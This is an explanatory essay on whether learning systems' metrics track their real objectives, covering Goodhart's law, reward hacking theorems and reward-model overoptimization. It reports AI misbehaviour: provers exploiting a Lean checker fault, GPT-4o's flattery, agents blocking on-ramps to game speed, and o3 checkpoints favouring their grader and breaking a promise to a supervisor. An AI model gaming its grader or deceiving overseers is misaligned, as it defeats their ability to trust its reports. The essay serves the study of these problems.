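# Whether a Learning System's Outcome Metric Can Track Its Real Objective

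## Outcome metrics and the objectives they stand for

A learning system changes its later behaviour in response to recorded results. Examples include a search engine that moves a page up the list after many people click on it, a chatbot whose developers retrain it on users' ratings, and a software agent that keeps notes on past tasks and deletes notes that did not help. Each exists to deliver some value, its real objective (V), which is usually slow, expensive or impossible to observe in full. The system therefore records an outcome metric (M) that is easier to observe, such as a click, a rating or a finished task. The metric's validity is how closely M agrees with V in the setting where the system uses it.

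The same substitution also occurs when organisations act on data. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a study of decision-support software, lists models that predict the cost of a patient's care in place of medical need, and re-arrest in place of reoffending. A learning system does this repeatedly, because it acts on the substitute, collects more data on it, and acts again.

### The learning loop

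The loop has four steps. The system acts, for example by ranking pages, answering a question or looking up a note. It measures the result with M and records it. It changes something that affects its later behaviour, such as a model's numerical weights, the order of a list or the contents of a memory. Then it acts again, and the next result shows whether M went up or down. This catches many mistakes. If a search engine promotes a dull page and people ignore it, the page gets fewer clicks and moves down the ranking.

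However, no step of the loop compares M with V. Suppose the page has a misleading title, so people click, read two lines and leave without finding what they came for. The click count rises, the engine promotes the page, more people see it, and the count rises again. Because a mistake can show up in the record only as a low value of M, further rounds reinforce the bad ranking.

The record also holds results only for the actions the system took. In Guerdan and colleagues' bail example, a court can observe re-arrest only among the defendants it released. Likewise, a search engine collects no clicks on pages it never shows.

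Schaul (2024) generalizes the point about feedback in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*. Schaul imagines a learning agent in a closed system, which has no inputs or outputs. An observer outside the system judges how well the agent performs, and that judgement defines the system's true purpose. Since nothing enters the system, the agent never receives the observer's judgement and has to learn from internal proxies, such as a reward function, a store of preferences, or an automated critic. Whoever builds the system must therefore make the proxies match the observer's judgement at the start, and the match must last for as long as the agent keeps changing.

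Keeping a metric in agreement with its objective over time is harder than getting the two to agree at first. A reward function may rank a beginner's attempts correctly and still misrank those of an agent that has had a million rounds to find the function's weak points. Schaul calls a badly designed critic or reward function that becomes exploitable over time the "most common pitfall". He denies that reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by reward, avoids this problem through its reputed ability to correct itself: "what can self-correct is behaviour given feedback, but not feedback itself". Even with good feedback, the agent needs broad enough experience and enough computing power, since a signal that always ranks better behaviour higher does not guarantee that the agent will ever come across that behaviour.

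Few working systems are closed. A search engine takes in new clicks every second, but this only partly exempts it from the argument, because the new data is mostly more M. A billion new clicks measure clicking very precisely, but not whether anybody found what they needed. Correcting the metric requires observations of V, which are hard to collect. Schaul's survey of the signals used to train language models describes the same trade-off. Human preferences are aligned by definition, but people have to keep supplying them. A reward model trained on stored preferences runs without people, but the agent can exploit it.

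### Two gaps

In *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026) describe three points in a row: the system, the evaluation and the target. Anyone can measure the gap between the system and the evaluation, because the system's score is that measurement. The gap between the evaluation and the target is much harder to measure, since that takes some knowledge of what searchers really needed. They observe that most research on search engines assumes the evaluation is correct and tries to improve the score.

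A metric can be measured accurately and still be a poor stand-in for the real objective. Hyperlinks between pages are extremely useful in web search, but several teams that tried using them in early rounds of the web track at TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search systems, concluded that they were at best no help. The teams had measured their systems accurately, but the test tasks and the criteria for relevance did not resemble the way people use the web.

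Developers can also deliberately narrow the gap between a system and its evaluation without narrowing the gap between the evaluation and real searchers. In 2024 Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz, knowing that a TREC track was using UMBRELA, a tool in which a language model judges relevance, submitted a system that re-ranked its results according to UMBRELA's own output. The system rated well, but any difference between UMBRELA's judgments and a real searcher's remained. Evaluators used to be protected by their greater resources, since a search engine must answer within a second, whereas an evaluation could take days and employ people. That advantage shrinks as language models get cheaper, because a system can then run the evaluator itself.

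The best available evidence about the target is a gold label, a judgement from someone who had the need and knows the subject. Thomas and colleagues treat these judgements as the standard for testing every other evaluation. They also report that the computer scientist Justin Zobel claims the gap between evaluation and target can never close. They consider this a reasonable hypothesis, but think it leaves open how small a gap is small enough.

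### What "close" means

Psychologists met this problem long before computer scientists did, and most of the vocabulary is theirs. A construct is the attribute somebody wants to measure, and construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures it. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use the example of socioeconomic status, which nobody can observe directly and which researchers often estimate from income. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a 2026 paper on work-sample tests, takes two ways a measure can fail from the psychologist Samuel Messick. The measure can leave out part of the construct, or it can vary with something else. Income fails in both ways, because it leaves out wealth and education and can vary with the calendar. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch report on a British benefits system that could count wages paid on 30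 March and 29 April as a single month's income, and so cut the claimant's payment.

Concurrent validity is agreement with another measure of the same thing. For instance, a new questionnaire on customer satisfaction should rank a chain's shops in roughly the same order as an established one. Such agreement is weaker evidence of validity than it seems, because both measures can be wrong in the same way. Thomas and colleagues point out that a relevance score may match clicks merely because both are affected by the search terms in a page's title.

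A measure has predictive validity if it successfully forecasts an outcome that it ought to forecast. A driving test has it if the people who pass comfortably later have fewer accidents. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) grouped predictive and concurrent validity together because investigators test both by correlating the measure with an independent criterion. For a learning system, the natural criterion is a sample of gold labels.

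Reliability is a different property: the measure gives the same result when somebody repeats it. A tape measure is reliable if two readings of one person's height agree. A tape with its first two centimetres missing would pass that test perfectly and still be wrong every time. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), on language models as judges, assigns random errors to reliability and systematic errors to validity, and for a learning system the difference is large. Suppose M and V share a scale, and write the recorded result of a behaviour x as

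M(x) = V(x) + b(x) + ε,

where ε is random error that averages to zero and b(x) is the systematic error, or bias, for that behaviour. Over many records ε washes out and b(x) does not. The difference between the average scores of two behaviours x and y then settles at

[V(x) − V(y)] + [b(x) − b(y)].

If the metric's bias is the same for behaviours x and y, it cancels, and the loop picks the better one even though every score is off. If y is better but the bias favours x by more than y's real advantage, the loop picks x, and more data only make it more likely to do so.

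Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites by Catalina Toma and colleagues, who found that men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. If everyone added two centimetres, the profiles would still rank people correctly by height. Because men exaggerate more, comparisons between men and women are inaccurate, and collecting more profiles will not correct the error.

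To be "close" enough to use, a metric does not have to equal V, but it has to rank the behaviours open to the system in the same order as V, or misplace only those that differ little in V. This also explains why psychologists now apply validity to the interpretation and use of a score rather than to the test that produced it, a principle that *Measuring the Human Contribution* also traces to Messick. A click count may be good for estimating traffic but poor for ranking pages. Once a system optimises the count, it moves towards behaviours for which nobody has yet compared M with V.

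### Search engines, assistants and knowledge stores

A retrieval system finds documents for a query, and some systems now pass those documents to a language model that writes the answer. The operator can easily count clicks, but the searcher wants a useful result and clicks before reading the page to find out whether it is one. The long-term objective may be different again. Thomas and colleagues report that Netflix optimised its recommendations for clicks and did not achieve its goal of keeping subscribers.

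An assistant is a chatbot or agent that answers questions and carries out tasks. Its developers can count signs of approval, such as thumbs-up clicks, but the user needs help that is correct and still looks good a month later. OpenAI gave too much weight to such signals in one version of its GPT-4o model, and users soon complained of flattery. The ratings were gold labels in the sense that they came from real users with real needs, but they recorded approval, which was only part of what OpenAI was aiming for.

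A knowledge store is a collection of facts or lessons that a system writes, keeps and later reads back. The system can easily count how often it uses each one. *When to Forget* (Simsek, 2026) proposes keeping two counters for each stored memory, one for the successful tasks in which it appeared and one for the failures, and retiring memories with a poor record. The counters track how useful a memory is, or at least how often it appears in tasks that succeed or fail. They don't measure whether the memory is true, since a false memory can appear in many successful tasks without affecting the results.

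### Computer-checked proof

In mathematics the gap between metric and objective can be very small. A formal proof spells out every step down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic, so a program can check it all. Lean is the most popular such program among mathematicians, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. In Schaul's worked example, which uses a proof checker, the observer wants a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The agent receives one point for each new proof, accepted by the checker, of any statement in a fixed collection, and it may add its own lemmas to a separate store for later use. Schaul concedes that choosing mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback. Even so, M counts proofs of many statements, although V is a proof of only the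 Riemann hypothesis. An agent that kept finding new proofs of easy theorems would score well, and the design relies on the hope that skill at proving them will eventually be enough to prove the hypothesis.

The Riemann hypothesis now has a proof of this kind. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof in 17 million lines of Lean, too long for any person to check by reading. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it on four criteria: the formal statement of the hypothesis is correct, the code compiles, the theorem it proves is exactly that statement, and the proof is valid. Machines did most of the checking for the last three. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools compared the statements, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. For the first, the communities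 relied on experts in Lean and number theory, who had vetted the statement's wording in Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics.

AI models found a spate of bugs in proof checkers in 2026, according to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026). Lean's developers responded by encouraging more independent checkers, 36 at the latest count, and Breitner wrote one that comes with a formal proof of its soundness. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on a fault in one Lean command, which reported success although the proof had never passed the core checker. The two accounts are compatible because that fault lay outside the core, and a model trained by reward can exploit a fault without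 intending to cheat, since it is rewarded for whatever the software accepts.

When several checkers agree, this part of the gap is close to zero, but the formal statement may still not mean what people intended. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The code looks right and compiles, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

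A statement that is too weak is more dangerous to a learning system than a false one, because the system will prove it and collect the point. A false statement can't be proved, which helps expose the error. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates both problems with the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. The theorem is false if it omits the condition that the set is not empty. Swapping "for every" and "there exists" makes it trivially true and unrelated to maxima. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, the same paper found some drift in meaning in 19% of the statements that a leading AI system had translated into Lean.

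Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks over five widely used sets of Lean problems and their variants. They got 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with mechanical proof of a defect, such as a counterexample or a set of conditions that nothing can satisfy. Many of the sets overlap, so these figures are not error rates. Sometimes the mismatch is easy to see. Of 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, Xena counts around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that the code did so, but a reader who used the presence of Lean code as the metric would have been misled.

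Reading the statement can also be slow. Xena describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and no one is known to claim to have checked them all. Xena argues that the completed proof is the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence that the statement isn't false, but much poorer evidence that it isn't weaker than the intended theorem.

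For now, the remedy depends partly on human review. Epoch AI, a research group that tests models on open conjectures, had a mathematician review every statement its software translated before accepting proofs of it. *Formal Conjectures*, a 2026 paper from Google DeepMind and others, describes a library of 7,559 formal statements. Its maintainers require expert review and also run automated provers over the collection, since an unexpected proof or disproof often exposes a faulty statement. They have fixed 291 such faults, not all of which arose in translation. For example, Paul Erdős's problem 978 in the standard catalogue asks whether a certain expression avoids high powers infinitely often. Repeated attempts to formalise it showed that the question itself needed several extra conditions, which mathematicians had to settle before any checker could be useful.

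## When a better score means a better outcome

People who call a metric M "close" to its objective V may mean one of three things. M and V may correlate in past data, as when pages with more clicks have usually been more useful. M may rank the available options in the same order as V, so that of any two pages, the one with more clicks is also more useful. Or the option with the highest M may be good by V, even if M ranks the other options wrongly. A learning system needs the third property because optimisation moves it towards the highest score, but past data mostly give evidence of correlation.

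### Agreement on average

Suppose 1,000 options have true values V from 1 to 1,000, and M scores every option at its true value except the worst, which it scores at 1,001. The correlation between M and V is 0.994, and M orders 99.8% of pairs correctly, with errors only in the 999 pairs that include the worst option. But a system that chooses the option with the highest score will choose the worst one.

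If the metric M ranked every pair of options correctly by their true value V, the highest score would always belong to the best option. But confirming this would require knowing V for every option, which would make M unnecessary, so in practice people check a sample. If M gave the top score to one bad option out of 1,000, a random sample of 50 would miss it 95% of the time, but a search for the highest score would select it. A metric could also score 999 options at random and give the top score to the best one, in which case the system would choose the best option even though the metric's correlation with V was close to zero.

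Concurrent validity, or agreement with a second measure, has a further weakness: correlation does not chain. Suppose an automatic rating A correlates at 0.6 with users' ratings B, and B correlates at 0.6 with lasting benefit C. If r and s are the two known correlations, the third can lie anywhere in the range

rs ± √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)),

which here is 0.36 ± 0.64, or from −0.28 to 1. To get the lowest value, let E be some feature of the answers that is unrelated to B, and let A = 0.6B + 0.8E and C = 0.6B − 0.8E, with B and E both on a standard scale. Flattery that users neither reward nor punish could play the part of E, if the automatic rating favours it and it does harm in the long run. A and C each agree fairly well with B, but they agree with different parts of it. Only when r² + s² is more than 1 must the third correlation be positive, so two equal links would each have to exceed 0.71.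 Medical researchers have the same difficulty with surrogate endpoints, such as blood pressure measured in place of heart attacks.

### Choosing the best of many

Random error has a milder effect. Let V follow a standard normal distribution across the options, and let M be V plus independent noise with the same distribution. The correlation between V and M is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Since V and the noise contribute equally to the variation in M, an option's expected V is half its score.

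Suppose an option's true value V and the metric's error are independent standard normal variables, and its score M is their sum. M then has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 10 standard normal draws averages 1.54, so if a system selects the option with the highest M out of 10, that option's score averages 2.18. Its expected V is half that, 1.09. With 1,000 options, the highest M averages 4.58 and the expected V is 2.29, while a system with a perfect metric would select an option with an average V of 3.24.

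As a forecast of V, M is too high, and the gap grows from 1.09 to 2.29 as the number of options increases. But V also rises, and it stays at 71% of what was attainable however many options there are, so with this kind of error, optimising harder always increases V.

That result depends on how the error is distributed. A different metric could be exact except for adding 10 points to one option in 1,000, chosen at random. Its correlation with V would be 0.95, much higher than the noisy metric's.

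| Metric | Correlation with V | Expected V, best of 10 | Expected V, best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 1.54 | 3.24 |
| Equal normal noise | 0.71 | 1.09 | 2.29 |
| Exact, with rare misfires | 0.95 | 1.52 | 1.37 |

With 10 options, the chance of a misfire is only 1%, so the metric is almost perfect. The chance rises to 63% with 1,000 options, and when a misfire occurs, the system picks it even though its true value is usually ordinary. Choosing among 1,000 options therefore gives a worse result than choosing among 10, and a worse result than using the noisy metric. Expected V falls to a minimum of about 0.9 at around 3,000 options, then slowly recovers because the system can pick the best of many misfires of the same size.

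### Heavy-tailed error

This recovery doesn't happen if the misfires have no typical size, because a wider search then keeps finding bigger ones. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) worked out when recovery fails. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, which means e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive t. Financial returns are a familiar example. When heavy-tailed values are added together, a very large total usually comes from one extreme value rather than several moderately large ones.

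Let M = V + X, where the error X is independent of V, and suppose the system keeps only the options that score above a threshold. Kwa and colleagues proved that if X is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above) and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected V of the remaining options approaches the average for all options as the threshold rises, so in the limit selection does no better than random choice. If instead the tail of X falls faster than any exponential, and V has no upper limit, expected V rises without limit.

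The result matters for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train assistants. Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then train the assistant to score well on it. To stop the assistant from giving answers that the reward model scores wrongly, they usually penalise its KL divergence from the original model. If the original model gives answer x with probability Q(x) and the trained model gives it with probability P(x), the KL divergence is the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all answers.

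With heavy-tailed reward, the divergence penalty can fail completely. Suppose the assistant behaves as before except that, with probability c/t, it gives an answer scoring above t. Its average score rises by at least about c. The divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of how much more common those answers have become, and for a heavy-tailed distribution this approaches zero as t grows. So a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with almost no divergence from the original model. If V has a light tail, such a small divergence can't improve it much.

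The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails, though random inputs to one of them gave ambiguous results. An automated search for high-scoring strings found nothing extreme enough to exploit easily. But light tails guarantee a good outcome only when the error is independent of V, and they think that condition fails in practice. They give a counterexample to show that it is not enough for the error to average zero at every level of V. In it, V is standard normal, and M is exact except where V lies between −1 and 1, where it carries noise with a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all the very high scores then come from that range. They say that expected V approaches 0 as selection on M gets stronger. It actually approaches 1, because selection still favours the upper edge of the range, but either way V stops improving while M keeps rising.

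### Four ways a metric comes apart from its goal

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it.

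Regressional Goodhart occurs when a metric is a noisy measure of the goal. Selecting for high scores also selects for the difference between the metric and the goal, so progress on the goal falls short of the score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any metric.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches conditions unlike those in which people observed the relationship between the metric and the objective. This can happen because the model of that relationship is too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, and the terms it omits are small in ordinary cases but large at the extremes. The relationship itself can also change. For example, a wind gauge may read correctly up to its design limit but too low above it, so its readings no longer track storm damage. Similarly, a little warmth in a chatbot's answers may both please and help users, but the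 flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update went well past the point where pleasing users also helped them.

Causal Goodhart can occur even when the metric is measured without error, because acting on the system changes the relationship between the metric and the objective. Building windmills where the wind is strongest slows the wind. Two school tests may correlate because both depend on general test-taking skill, and a teacher who drills that skill in every pupil will weaken the correlation. In the crudest case, a teacher changes the grades. A subtler case involves language models. Informative answers tend to be long, so picking the longest answers from a set may improve quality, but training a model to write longer answers may only add words.

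Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. In a possibly untrue story from colonial India, the British paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. The other agent doesn't have to be responding to a reward. A publisher who knows that a search engine overrates pages with a certain feature can choose pages with that feature from among those that already suit the publisher, and the engine will then tend to select them.

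These mechanisms often occur together, but they call for different evidence. Averaging more measurements helps only against random noise. A relationship that changes at the extremes can be detected only by observing V in the region the system is moving into. Testing for causal effects requires intervening and measuring what happens to V. In the adversarial case, the relationship may change again as soon as the other side learns of the new metric.

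### Unhackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set a much stricter standard, under which raising the metric never lowers the objective. They compare policies, which are rules giving the probability of each action in each state. M and V are hackable if there are two policies such that M ranks the first higher and V ranks the second higher, and unhackable otherwise. Ties don't violate this standard, so an unhackable metric may score some policies equally even when V ranks one above another.

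"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the robot's reward covers only the attic and bedroom, the reward is unhackable with respect to the owner's values, because no choice of rooms earns more reward than another while being worth less to the owner. If the reward covers only the attic, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the other two rooms, which would be worth 1 point more to the owner.

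This works only because the robot must choose a definite set of rooms. If it can act at random, even the better reward ranks some plans wrongly. Cleaning only the attic earns a reward of 1 and is worth 1 to the owner. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the bedroom half the time, earns an average reward of 0.5 but is worth an average of 1.5 to the owner.

The general theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and actions, all states reachable, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action (or also on the next state, which is equivalent on average). A policy's value is its expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. Suppose the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means it has some volume. Then any two reward functions that are unhackable with respect to each other, and not constant across the set, must rank its policies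 in the same order. The only safe metrics are therefore those that rank the policies in the same order as V and those that give every policy the same value.

We can describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Its value is the sum of those frequencies weighted by the rewards, so each reward function divides the space of frequencies into parallel layers, and policies in the same layer have equal value. If the layers of M are not parallel to those of V, and the set of policies has volume in this space, then from any point inside the set some small change raises M and lowers V.

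Restricting the policies helps only if it removes that room. Keeping only the policies that score almost as well as possible, or only those that are nearly deterministic, doesn't remove it, because both sets still have volume. For a finite set, Skalse and colleagues proved that every V has at least one unhackable metric that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, provided that at least two of the policies behave differently. A company choosing among five finished versions of a ranking program has a finite set, but a training process that adjusts probabilities continuously usually doesn't. The theorem also establishes only that a suitable metric exists, and as the attic-only reward shows, a plausible simplification may not be one.

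Their standard is deliberately strict: a metric is hackable if it and the real objective rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if no optimiser would ever find those policies. They give the example of a dishwashing robot that scores badly on washing dishes because it is solving climate change instead. They note that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking".

### Correlated proxies

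A more usable standard takes the system's existing behaviour as a baseline. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) fix a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before RLHF. They call M an r-correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation r with V over the states and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for M does worse on V than the base policy, and M is hackable if an optimal policy for M does so. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and calls it less strict than the one in Skalse and colleagues' theorem.

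In one traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. V is the total time everyone spends commuting, counted as a negative so that shorter commutes raise V, and M is the average speed. Under normal driving, V and M rise together. When the self-driving cars optimise average speed, they block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway flows freely, but the cars on the ramps never arrive, so V falls sharply. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation under normal driving gave no information about what happens when cars do.

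Laidlaw and colleagues then prove a lower bound on the true improvement. Write ΔV and ΔM for a policy's gains over the base policy, and σ_V and σ_M for the standard deviations of V and M under the base policy. Then

ΔV/σ_V ≥ (1/r) · [ΔM/σ_M − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence. It is the ratio of how often the new policy produces each state-action pair to how often the base policy does, averaged over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. The bound applies only if everything the new policy does is something the base policy sometimes does. It increases with the rise in the metric and is reduced by a penalty for behaviour that was unfamiliar under the base policy. The penalty is smaller when the correlation is higher.

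The bound is cautious in the noise example. Choosing the best of n gives a χ² of n²/(2n − 1) − 1, which is 4.26 for the best of 10. With r at 0.71, the guaranteed gain in V is 0.11, while the actual gain is 1.09. The guaranteed gain is largest, at 0.32, for the best of 4, and there is none beyond the best of 12. The guarantee is this weak because it has to hold for every metric with that correlation, including those with large errors among the top scores, and not only for those whose error is harmless noise.

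The formula suggests optimising M minus a penalty on χ². The table gives the median true reward in three of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, where higher (less negative) is better. For the penalised policy, it shows their best result with a χ² penalty on either states or states and actions.

| Simulation | Base policy | M alone | M with χ² penalty | Trained on V itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
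| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | −2.65 |

In traffic and glucose control, an imperfect metric with a suitable penalty achieved most of the possible improvement. In the pandemic simulation, where M left out the political damage from lockdowns, this approach achieved about a sixth of the possible improvement. These figures are for the penalty strength that worked best, which was found by measuring V. The penalty's effect also depends on what it compares. In the glucose simulation, giving slightly less insulin at each step is a small change in actions, but over time it leads to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the difference in the states reached detects this, unlike a penalty on the difference in actions.

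### Overoptimising a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements of the whole process, from first improvement to decline, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the necessary numbers, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and defined V as its score. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as M. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models, either by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest M, or by reinforcement learning.

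In both cases M kept rising, while V rose, levelled off and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these curves fitted V:

best-of-n: V = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: V = d(α − β log d)

For best-of-n, V peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, so larger reward models allowed more optimisation before V declined. The best-of-n formula, derived from data up to n = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

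Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in V mainly to the extremal Goodhart effect, because independent normal noise can make V rise more slowly than M but cannot make V fall. Their experiment probably understates the problem in one respect, since it leaves out any difference between the labels and what people really want. It also provides little evidence about adversarial effects, because they judged the models of the time too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

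*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found earlier for reinforcement learning also fits some methods that train directly on people's preferences, even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. The study used GPT-4's preferences to stand in for V, and the decline remained after correcting for the length of answers.

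The 2022 experiments did not yield a clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one: the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log N, K)),

where N is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the permitted KL divergence. In their model the true values of the answers are normal draws, and the system picks among them using only the comparisons. Picking from a larger pool helps by about the square root of the pool's logarithm, which accounts for the √K. But the system can't pick well among answers that the comparisons tell it nothing about, and this sets the other limit. The permitted divergence should therefore grow in step with log N. If it grows more slowly, the system forgoes improvement, and if it grows faster, the system starts to fit the reward model's errors.

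They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as V and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest of their trained reward models, √(log N) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, against 80.3% for √N. Plain log N explained 99.0%, so this experiment alone barely distinguishes it from √(log N). Under either fit, the peak gain grows slowly with the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 multiplies √(log N) by only 1.4.

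### Models that side with their grader

The optimiser described so far finds errors in the metric without representing the metric. A capable language model can also learn that it is being graded and work out what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

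Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A game-playing program that drives a boat in circles to collect points is hacking its reward without any concept of reward. A model that considers faking a software test, but decides against it because the grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking it. The second model behaves exactly as its developers intend. Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model do the same things as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

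Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whose preferences a model follows by changing what it believed about them. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a certain style of code and the company's leadership wanted the opposite. In the other's, the preferences were swapped. If the two copies then write code differently, the style each one uses shows whose preference counts for more. The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified the right party in most cases. The main exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

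They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions more strongly favored the grader over users, the company's leadership and a fictional EU law. Conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less, so later versions had probably not just become more responsive to the documents in general. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed on the other two.

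The results were starker in a test of honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then can't finish the job without it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So the late version could look very honest or very dishonest, depending on which grader its documents described. A developer who tested it only under a grader known to reward honesty would have seen a good score alongside a good outcome, and learned little about what would happen when the two diverged.

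It is uncertain how general the o3 result is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after a similar kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, so it does not overturn the o3 result, but it counts against the idea that any such training produces reward-seekers.

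Varied training may be part of the explanation. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A habit suited to one environment earns reward only there, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help in every environment. In the toy model, enough diversity lets reward-seeking become dominant even if it is very rare at the start. If real training works the same way, developers face a trade-off, because they also vary the training to keep a model from relying on the quirks of any single metric. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, aims to make such arguments quantitative. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the paper tests it on several training set-ups.

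### Limited pressure

People who work with imperfect metrics can fairly reply that the metrics work most of the time. Search engines that count clicks are far better than those that count nothing. In the examples above, using the metric with rare misfires to choose among 10 options yields 99% of the attainable value. V rose at first in every curve that Gao and colleagues measured with a reasonably trained reward model. Even experiments designed to produce reward hacking do not always succeed. Skalse and colleagues cite a study in which Pan and colleagues built flawed rewards by hand for nine settings, and optimising them led to hacking in five. Skalse and colleagues add that, with some care, reward hacking has so far usually been avoidable in practice.

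The theorems don't contradict this. Unhackability rules out harm under any amount of optimisation, along any path, but a system that makes modest changes to familiar behaviour needs a much weaker guarantee. Its new behaviour still resembles the old, so a good correlation between metric and objective in past data is evidence that a better score will mean a better outcome.

It is hard to tell when the pressure has stopped being modest, because M rises on both sides of the peak in V. The decline in V can also be abrupt. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which both rewards rose together until the true one suddenly collapsed. Pressure can also increase without anyone intending it, for example when a better training algorithm or a more capable model optimises the same metric more thoroughly. A KL limit is a poor way to compare pressure across methods, because in the 2022 experiments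 reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same point.

Fresh labels can increase the distance at which V peaks. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of dividing the same total distance d into k rounds and retraining the reward model on new judgements before each one. If α and β stayed the same in every round, the final V would be higher by βd log k. Ten rounds would add about 2.3βd, and a hundred would add only twice as much. None of this gain would recover losses from ordinary noise.

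## Measuring retrieval by clicks, relevance labels and task success

Developers of a search engine evaluate its results mainly using relevance labels, which assessors assign to pages in advance, and users' behaviour. Labels are expensive, but developers can reuse them for every new version of the engine. Behaviour costs almost nothing to record but is hard to interpret.

### Relevance labels and ranking scores

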